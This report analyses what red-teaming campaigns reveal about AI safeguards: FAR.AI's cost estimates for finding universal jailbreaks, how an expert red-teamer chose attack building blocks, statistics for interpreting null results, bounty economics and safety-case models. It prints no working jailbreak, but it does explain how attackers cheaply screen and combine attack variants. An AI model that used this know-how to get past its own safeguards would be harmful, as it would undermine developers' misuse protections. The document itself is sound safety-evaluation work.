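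Suppose each test costs five cents, 5% of variants pass the screen, 1 variant in 50 would pass both stages, and *D* is 2. The attacker runs an average of 12.75 tests per variant, which costs about 64 cents. Testing 50 variants costs $32, and the correction doubles this to $64. An attacker who skipped the screen would run all 103 tests on every variant and spend about $515.

The choice of method has a similarly large effect on the real figures. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, a jailbreak cost $24 on average, while finding one and confirming that it works cost an estimated $206 with the screen and $954 without it. All three prices are defensible. When the researchers varied their other assumptions, the amounts changed but the order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

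The near-duplicate correction is there because ten working jailbreaks may be ten separate ideas or one idea in ten versions. To compare two variants, the researchers divide the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any blocks common to the whole pool. If two variants have three blocks each and share two, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

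*N* = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is the chance that variant *i* passes both the screen and the full check, *r*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of variants *i* and *j*, and the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each variant paired with itself.

For ten equally reliable jailbreaks with no similarity to each other, *N* is 10 and the correction *D* is 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, *N* is 100/55, or about 1.8. *D* is then 10/1.8, so the estimated cost is multiplied by about 5.5. If all ten are identical, *N* is 1 and the estimated cost is multiplied by 10.

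This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool is just as likely to hit one of ten near-duplicates as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, so the duplicates shouldn't increase the effort that attacker needs. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different stock of building blocks, who might lack the idea all ten share. It also reflects how easily the developer could respond, since one fix might stop all ten.

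### A lower bound when nothing is found

When no variant is universal, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. The researchers instead work out how common universal jailbreaks could be without showing up in the sample. If a share *q* of all possible variants were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, so if universal jailbreaks were more common than this, the search would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one.

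The lower bound therefore uses 0.3%, the highest share consistent with the result. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 334 variants on average to find a universal jailbreak. The minimum cost is that number multiplied by the cost of testing each variant. If each test cost $10, the bound would be $3,340. FAR.AI's own bound is about $14,200.

This bounds only the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of variants were universal, an attacker would have about a 14% chance of finding one among the first 50, for roughly 15% of the average cost.

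The $14,200 bound is also a poor guide to how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ. Timm and colleagues give that figure for both models in every domain, and for the two weaker models in biology. The quick screen made the other estimates several times lower but left this one unchanged. The bound is best understood as the most this experiment could measure, so a model whose true cost was $20,000 would get the same figure as one whose true cost was $2 million.

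### What the expert added

Expert guidance made variants far more likely to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker trying random variants would need about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert-guided variants, one or two would usually be enough.

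The red-teamer's skill was mainly in knowing which building blocks to leave out. The random variants contained many that had no effect or made an attack less likely to work, while the red-teamer kept reusing a small set that had a good record. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

But the expert's attacks tended to succeed against the same models and in the same domains as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively but did not discover different kinds of weakness. A developer could therefore use cheap random search to find which domains need work, but would badly underestimate from the results how easily a skilled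 person could jailbreak the model.

The comparison is limited because all 500 expert-guided variants came from one person, and another expert might have done much better or worse. The rules also handicapped this person, who had to spread the variants evenly across the main types of attack and couldn't tailor them to a particular model or domain. FAR.AI didn't publish a separate price for the expert-guided jailbreaks. If each variant cost as much to test as a random one, the average cost per jailbreak would be about $5 for Grok 4.5 and $11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding the expert's pay. The actual cost was probably higher, because far more of these variants went on to the larger tests.

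### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. A variant could include a scripted follow-up message, but it did not change in response to the model's answers. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many variants and requests would have cost too much.

That omission matters most for the two models that withstood every attack. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The UK institute took only hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single cyber questions, which shows that $14,200 is not a minimum price for getting harmful answers. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said more generally that good results against non-adaptive attacks can give "a false sense of security".

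The building blocks were also mostly public, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. The statistical bound doesn't apply to attackers with original ideas, because they are outside the pool. All the tests took place in ordinary chat, so the prices may not hold for agents that use tools.

The prices cover only the use of the target model, not wages, toolkit development, or the cost of replacing accounts that a developer shuts down. They are also for a universal jailbreak, and someone who wants the answer to a single question may spend much less.

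### Rewards as a price signal

Bounties and contests offer another way to price jailbreaks. In the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan awarded $171,800 for about 62,000 successful attacks, or $2.77 each. Many of the attacks repeated one another, so the payout per new weakness was higher. People also entered for practice, reputation and job offers, so the prizes don't measure what the work was worth. Anthropic's first classifier bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, far below what most security specialists charge.

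The reward is a better guide to the effort needed to find a jailbreak than the average payment, because it affects how much effort a tester can justify. A tester who values an hour at $100 and expects a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000 can reasonably spend up to 35 hours trying. If someone claims the prize within days, the jailbreak probably cost less to find than the reward. If nobody claims it, the likely explanations are that the jailbreak is expensive to find, testers think their chances are poor, or too few capable people have access.

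Anthropic's standing reward of $35,000 is more than twice FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 for the cost of finding a jailbreak. If a jailbreak that met the bounty's terms cost about that much to find, a tester with FAR.AI's toolkit could make a profit, so a long period without a winner would suggest that the true cost is higher. This would be weak evidence, though, because the bounty covers only biology and requires answers to a whole set of questions, while FAR.AI accepts 75%.

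A bounty is also not a market price, because the developer is the only buyer, sets the reward before anyone knows how hard the task is, and decides which submissions qualify. A criminal group might value the same jailbreak at much more or much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly cautions that FAR.AI's figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

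### Specialists and novices

The $58 for Grok 4.5 covers only the search for a jailbreak by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. That toolkit includes the building blocks, a program to combine them, 360 test requests, a list of the content expected in each answer and an automated grader. If a specialist needed 200 hours at $100 an hour to build something similar, the toolkit would cost $20,000. A specialist who attacks ten models can spread that cost over all of them, but a novice who wants to attack one model once cannot.

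According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. A novice would still have to combine them, recognise which combinations work and judge whether the answers are correct. GAO's staff checked their attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and such checking could take a novice far more effort than the jailbreak.

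A jailbreak can also take a lot of work to find and almost none to reuse. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of cases in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged, so later users only had to copy it. Once a jailbreak is public, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the public, and attackers can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

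## What a campaign that finds nothing can establish

A campaign has a null result when it finds no jailbreak of the kind it looked for. The best-known example is from Anthropic, which announced that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. Such a result can come from strong safeguards or from weak testing. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does.

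To get from "our testers found nothing" to "the released system is hard to misuse", a developer needs five premises:

1. The testers were as able and as motivated as real attackers.
2. The system they tested is the one the public can use.
3. Graders recognised every success.
4. Repairs made during testing left no gaps and opened no new ones.
5. The testers had enough time.

Recent campaigns give reasons to doubt each of them.

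### Whether the testers match real attackers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected attackers to be motivated, because people could make money by using such a capable model for cyberattacks. Bounty hunters may have less reason to persist than a criminal group, which can use a jailbreak repeatedly and may expect to earn more from it than any developer would pay.

Whether a campaign finds a flaw depends as much on the testers' ability as on their motivation. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in one version of Anthropic's next-generation classifiers after bounty participants had found none. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have reported a null result for a system that had universal jailbreaks.

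*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this premise easier to satisfy by specifying the attacker as a novice acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The testers need only be more competent on average than such a person, with at least the same resources and information. The developer would hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them large sums for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. It would also drop contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, since testers can get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

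Experienced bounty hunters could plausibly meet this standard, but not if the attacker were a foreign intelligence service. A null result is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which attackers it has in mind. The developer could also check its testers by secretly leaving one weakness of known difficulty in the test version. If nobody found it, their failure to find others would be little evidence that there were none.

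### Whether the public gets the system that was tested

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how this premise can fail late in the process. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that finding it took them six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked, so it had no evidence on whether that version would stop the jailbreak.

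Developers also apply results from one system to another. OpenAI mostly relied on tests of GPT-5.5 to judge the safety of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra computation for each answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This sensibly saves effort, but a null result for Pro would then depend partly on OpenAI's judgement that the extra computation didn't matter. The public bounty for Fable 5 required a larger inference, because participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards.

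The released system can also be harder to misuse than the tested one. After release, the developer may ban accounts and detect patterns of misuse, obstacles that testers often don't face.

### Whether graders recognised every success

A campaign can end with no recorded jailbreak either because nobody found one or because the developer rejected the ones people found. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers grade submissions themselves using opaque rubrics, and that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak. It proposes public reporting channels and published rubrics, followed by an independent clearinghouse to evaluate reports.

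A null result also depends on what the developer excludes. In its first classifier bounty, Anthropic did not count flagged text that leaked through a technical fault, so the null result was correct for the classifier but not for the whole system.

The wording of a null result can also change between models. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but its headline claim for Fable 5 was about universal jailbreaks. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower if it is hard to use or if its discoverer keeps it secret. If the system card uses "critical severity" in the same way, a universal jailbreak could exist without being critical, so the two null results aren't equivalent.

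### Whether repairs left gaps

According to Penligent, a security vendor that examined the GPT-5.6 system card, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, even though OpenAI repeatedly made repairs and retested. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

A null result from replaying known jailbreaks after a repair can therefore mean very little. Suppose a reader finds a wording that makes the publisher's chatbot name a murderer, and the publisher blocks it. Trying that wording again will show whether the block works, but not whether a slightly different wording would still get the name. A repair could also create a new weakness, since retraining a model or a classifier changes how it handles other requests. Only a new search of the repaired version would reveal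 such weaknesses.

Clymer and colleagues also warn that safeguards can overfit to the testers. If a developer trains its safeguards on everything the testers try, the safeguards may become very good at stopping those testers without getting better at stopping anyone else. Clymer and colleagues would therefore let the developer learn from testers' attacks only through the same repair process that will run after release.

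### How common jailbreaks could still be

Even if the other premises hold, the testers may have stopped too soon. A simple model shows how much 1,000 hours can rule out. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and each find is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

*P*(none) = e^(−*λT*).

Setting the chance of finding nothing to 5% gives *λT* = ln 20, or about 3. If testers find no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one per 333 hours. If the true rate were higher, the campaign would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

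The bound doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, and it doesn't show how much lower the rate might be. A null result is poor evidence for whether jailbreaks are rare or extremely rare. At one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour campaign would find nothing 37% of the time, and at one per 10,000 hours, 90% of the time.

The bound is also only as accurate as the count of hours. If the Fable 5 bounty took 700 hours rather than the rough total of 1,000, the bound would be one jailbreak per 233 hours. For the first classifier bounty, the 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours gives bounds from one jailbreak per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

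Finding exactly one jailbreak raises the upper bound on the rate only from 3/*T* to 4.74/*T*. In Anthropic's bounty on the final version of its next-generation classifiers, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, so the upper bound is one per 366 hours. That is about as tight as the bound from a campaign that finds nothing in 1,000 hours.

The users of a public product can match these hours quickly. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If a product has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a week trying to jailbreak it, those 1,000 people would put in as many hours each week as the entire bounty. At the highest rate consistent with the null result, they would find about three jailbreaks a week, or 156 a year.

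This is an upper limit, so the true number could be far lower, but testing alone can hardly prove that. These users would spend 52,000 hours a year trying to find jailbreaks. To show with 95% confidence that they would find fewer than one a year on average, testers would need to spend 156,000 hours without finding any. That is a year of full-time work for about 78 people.

### Why the rate is not constant

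The calculation treats hours of testing as interchangeable, but testers differ greatly in skill. Suppose one person in 100 can find a universal jailbreak in about two hours, and the other 99 never can. The average is then one jailbreak per 200 hours, which the null result appears to rule out. But if 50 people chosen at random test for 20 hours each, the chance that none of them has the necessary skill is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most such campaigns would find nothing. A thousand attackers would include about ten who could find a jailbreak in about two hours.

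When skill varies this much, counting people is more informative than counting hours. If *n* testers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in the same time is about 3/*n*. For the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first classifier bounty, that is 1.6%. In the public demonstration that followed, four of 339 participants, or 1.2%, passed all eight levels. The comparison is rough because the task and the classifiers were different, but it shows that a null result from 183 people is compatible with several successes among the next few hundred.

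Testers also learn as they go, so later hours can be more productive than earlier ones. In the public demonstration, nobody had passed all the levels after five days and an estimated 2,600 hours. The constant-rate model would then give an upper bound of about one success per 870 hours. Even at that rate, the remaining 1,100 hours would produce an average of 1.3 successes, with about a 4% chance of four or more. Four participants succeeded in those hours, after they had had time to learn how the classifiers behaved and Anthropic had added cash prizes partway through the week.

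Members of the public can also post a jailbreak online, where others can use it without repeating the work, whereas participants in a private bounty usually can't share what they find. Clymer and colleagues point out that the person who publishes a jailbreak may not intend any harm. For a public product, the time until someone first finds and shares a jailbreak can therefore matter more than the time an average attacker would need to find one. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the outside developments that can affect a model after testing.

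### Evidence from software bug bounties

Software companies have run bug bounties for much longer than AI developers, so their records show more clearly how finds accumulate. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne paid up to February 2016.

Most programmes began with a burst of bug discoveries. The weekly number then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, researchers find about 40% as many bugs in week 10 as in week 1, and about 21% as many in week 52. The decline is slow enough that, if the pattern continued, the second year would bring about half as many bugs as the first.

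Individuals run out of ideas much faster. Within a single programme, the frequency of a researcher's *k*th find fell as about *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* finds rose as about *k*^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it fell as about *k*^−0.45 and was about 35% of its initial value by the tenth find. Researchers could do better by moving to a new programme. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' statistical models, each programme launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme.

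When a standing jailbreak bounty goes months without a valid report, people may have stopped looking, though the developer may cite those months as evidence of strong safeguards. If most of the skilled participants left after the first few weeks, the later months add little evidence.

New participants make up for this. Across the 35 programmes, the number of bugs grew in proportion to *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many researchers yielded about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the different skills and habits of mind each person brings. They recommend that organisers focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

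Company size may explain part of the relationship, because a large company has more software to examine and also attracts more researchers. Jailbreak campaigns also differ from ordinary bug bounties, because a website may have hundreds of small, separate bugs, while a universal jailbreak is rare and may take weeks to build. Newcomers would need both skill and time. But the study gives a good reason to discount a second null result from the same testers, who have probably already tried their best ideas. Another 1,000 hours from equally skilled new testers would be stronger evidence.

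### Residual vulnerability

A residual vulnerability is a weakness that remains in the released system after testing and repair. There is strong evidence that current models have them. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by December 2025, and in February 2026 it reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks in heavily tested systems.

Anthropic accepts this too, and more fully than the headline about 1,000 hours might suggest. Its system card for Fable 5 describes jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and in a later statement on the model the company said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

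Given this record, a null result should change people's beliefs about the cost of a jailbreak much more than their beliefs about whether one exists. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 95% belief that a model has a universal jailbreak, and thinks the campaign had a 60% chance of finding it. After a null result, the probability that one exists is

(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05) ≈ 88%.

The evaluator should still expect a jailbreak to exist, but has good reason to think it is not among the easiest to find. FAR.AI reached the same kind of conclusion in monetary terms, putting a lower bound of about $14,200 on the average cost of finding a jailbreak.

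### How a null result can support a safety case

A developer that assumes its safeguards will eventually fail can still argue in a safety case that the overall risk is low. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues give an example for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They aim to show that the assistant's contribution to expected harm stays below a chosen threshold.

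The developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester tries to get them answered, which produces a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The developer then uses these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would slow an attacker down. In simplified form, the yearly risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this risk with and without the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

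The red-team results determine *p*(*t*) for the guarded assistant. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* answers, an unguarded assistant provides them in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker needs an additional *E*(*r*) days to get past them, so

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker gets the same help, but later. With an unguarded assistant, an attacker who needs 300 answers and gets ten a day would finish in 30 days. If getting past the safeguards first takes 60 days, the attacker would finish on day 90.

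The following hypothetical example has 100 attempts a year. Half the attackers give up after 30 days and the other half after 90.

| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 5% | 3 |
| Unguarded assistant | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Guarded assistant | 2% | 10% | 6 |

The unguarded assistant adds 17 successes a year, and the guarded one adds three. Attackers can jailbreak the guarded assistant, but many give up before it has helped them much. Whether three more successes a year are acceptable depends on how much damage each would cause.

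In this framework, a jailbreak that took a lot of effort to find can be better evidence than a null result, because it gives the developer a measured point on the curve. When nobody succeeds, each tester's curve stays at zero for as long as that person worked, and the developer has to guess what would happen with more time. Testers in the first classifier bounty averaged 26 hours, so their results can't show what a determined attacker would achieve in 100 hours, let alone 60 days.

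### Adding bans, monitoring and repair

Account bans slow attackers down, but they also disrupt testing, because banned testers spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers continue after they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their scores. A separate team measures the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. For example, if a jailbreak would trigger three bans and each new account takes two days to obtain, the developer adds six days.

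Fixing safeguards quickly limits how long an attacker can use a jailbreak. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, that people post online or that bounty hunters report. If testers find too few jailbreaks to measure how much these updates help, the developer can make variations of one successful attack, give them to different testers and see how long each keeps working.

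The developer also needs time to react when a serious jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. Both figures are illustrative, and different assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

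Developers already use parts of this approach. Anthropic aimed to make any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and relied on monitoring to catch attacks that succeeded. It began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes barriers at several points on the path to severe harm, including systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It also commits OpenAI to continuous automated red-teaming after release.

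The argument is weakest for harms that happen quickly. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attack takes at least two weeks of work, and they leave faster threats for future research. An attacker who needs only one answer, or who can use a newly found software flaw the same day, may finish before the developer notices the jailbreak. The UK institute got single answers to cyber requests from Fable 5 within hours, so a developer that found no universal jailbreak and set a one-month deadline for repairs would not have ruled out this kind of misuse.

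The numbers are also uncertain, because nobody knows how many people will attempt a rare crime next year or how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model". They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The model's main advantage is that critics can see and dispute each assumption, which they can't do with a statement that testers found nothing.

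### The UK institute's five steps

Clymer and colleagues built their example on a process that the UK institute proposed in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions they make;
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use;
3. gather and document evidence that these are sufficient;
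4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The plan has three groups of safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep attackers from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. A null result from a jailbreak campaign usually concerns only system safeguards.

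Under this process, a null result is one piece of evidence among several. The institute also lists automated attacks and tests on fixed sets of requests, and it wants third parties to gather the evidence or review what the developer has gathered.

Under the reassessment plan, a null result in effect holds only for a limited time. A campaign run in June can't test an attack that someone invents in September. Bounties that stay open after release can help find such later attacks. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that these programmes could be useful for reducing the risk from people who bypass safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

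The developer has to make the hardest judgement, which is how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests setting thresholds on measured effectiveness, so that outsiders can see how a test result led to a release decision.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Claude 2 and the models at DEF CON. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

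If a developer will release a model whatever the testers find, a null result played no part in the decision, which is a serious objection to relying on null results. Feffer and colleagues also see a problem in who does the testing. A developer's own staff have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who might recommend it usually have no power to make it happen.

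A null result can also be misleading because of how testers spend their time. In the crowdsourced exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, people had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce. More difficult areas might have gone untested, and a report could then list no failures there. Developers also published so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes worked.

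*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case from observations at DEF CON. The organisers had chosen 21 specific challenges in advance, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, so the exercise could not reveal kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming doesn't work as a "seal of approval", because it covers only the tests that people run. It is also poorly suited to contested questions such as whether a system is fair, since testers may disagree about what counts as a failure.

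Others object that red-teaming is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that it concentrates on technical faults in models and is only a small part of the tools needed. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability* says red-teaming "is not a plan". It can find faults in a developer's plans, but it can't replace them or protect people's rights.

### Replies to the critics

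Feffer and colleagues report that in all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence therefore supports using red-teaming to find problems, though it undermines using a null result to show that there are none.

Red-teaming practice has also improved since those earlier exercises. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety concerns can delay a release, but not that red-teaming findings alone caused the delay. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team responds to sceptics by describing realistic attacks on complete products rather than on the models alone. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of three public events, calls red-teaming an "early and promising" approach.

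Campaigns for universal jailbreaks also meet some of the conditions that Friedler and colleagues set for useful red-teaming. Organisers can define success fairly precisely, for example as answers to every question in a set, which avoids much of the disagreement over fairness. Anthropic ran its Fable 5 campaign as part of a broader assessment that included capability tests and monitoring. But confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from examining most of the evidence, and Friedler and colleagues consider openness important for public trust.

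The complaint that repairs go unverified remains strong. A well-resourced government institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and the developer responded, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. Ordinary readers of a system card have far less information than the institute had.

Developers could answer the most damaging criticism by stating before a campaign which findings would delay a release, and by having an outside body check the final version. A null result would then be more credible, because the findings named in advance would have delayed the release.

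## Comparing one model generation with the next

Developers and governments also use red-teaming to test whether a new model is harder to misuse than an older one. The best-known comparison is in the UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on one leading model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

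### Ten minutes and seven hours

Both of the institute's tests concerned biological misuse, and both ended when an expert had an attack that made the model comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. The two attacks worked about equally well.

The institute did not name the models or say whether one company made both, so the later model may not be the earlier one's successor. The testers broke the first model with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Part of the gap may therefore be due to what other people had published by the time of each test.

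The testers' growing experience probably had the opposite effect, since an hour of their work in the second test may have accomplished more than an hour in the first. The institute could have separated these effects by trying the new jailbreak on the older model and by timing a team that didn't know the public attack.

Each of the two times is also a single observation. If the chance of success had been constant throughout each test, a 42-fold difference between them would be compatible with a true ratio of anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600 (a 95% interval), which only just rules out no difference. The direction of the change is more credible than its size because the institute can point to a cause. Several companies had added safety training and real-time monitoring, and were putting more effort into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks.

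### Uneven progress

The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so it compares systems by how much effort it takes to break them. That effort varied a great deal, even among very recent models. Some could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes most of this variation to how much work each company put into its defences and which models it chose to protect.

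The same model could also take much longer to jailbreak for biology than for other subjects. Developers have concentrated on biological misuse, and the institute notes that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users. The model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The seven-hour figure comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is a poor guide to how safeguards improved elsewhere.

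Open-weight models showed much less progress. Anyone running a copy can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control. The institute jailbroke them about as quickly as it did poorly defended closed models.

The institute based its finding that more capable models are hardly any more robust on a comparison between models' scores on the science test GPQA and how often attacks from the 2025 agent contest succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability account for about 10% of the variation in robustness on this measure. If the comparison covered about 20 models, a link at least this strong would appear nearly one time in five even if capability and robustness were unrelated. A moderate relationship could still exist, but a developer can't count on a more capable model being safer.

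Better safeguards on the leading models can still delay misuse. The institute cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If a dangerous ability first appears in a well-defended closed model, governments and companies have roughly that long to prepare before a model with much weaker protection can do the same.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, three months after Fable 5, and changed both its headline claim and its rules. It had claimed no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it claimed no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which it describes as easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and universal on a model that greatly helps attackers. The new claim rules out less. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Opus 5 also meet the new standard, so the standard doesn't distinguish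 between the generations.

Anthropic now lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps defenders. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore probably not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

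Two of the firms that had tested Fable 5's safeguards worked on the same tasks again, so their results come closest to a repeated human test.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs: effort | About ten days, on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests |
| Trajectory Labs: result | One software exploit and several simpler tasks | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
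| 10a Labs: effort | About 20 hours on one task | Over 6,700 prompts |
| 10a Labs: result | No jailbreak | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |

Fable 5.1's better results in the Trajectory Labs tests are not directly comparable with Fable 5's, because the target, the units of effort and the rules all changed. The firm reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system card classes one as permitted because the model had found and repaired a vulnerability. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 supplied only material that the policy allows, such as fixes and general explanations. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but a weaker model contributed the critical parts. Under Fable 5's stricter rules, some of the 11 might have counted as minor jailbreaks.

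Trajectory Labs also found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, this gives a 95% upper bound of one per 25 hours, much looser than the bound of one per 333 hours implied by Fable 5's public bounty.

Anthropic was more careful in comparing results from its automated attacker. In June, SC Media reported that the attacker had succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic had revised the test by removing two tasks, adding seven, upgrading a grader and standardising the number of runs. It then retested Fable 5 and two other models on the revised version, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The June figure for Fable 5 can't be compared directly with the September figure for Fable 5.1, because they come from different versions of the test.

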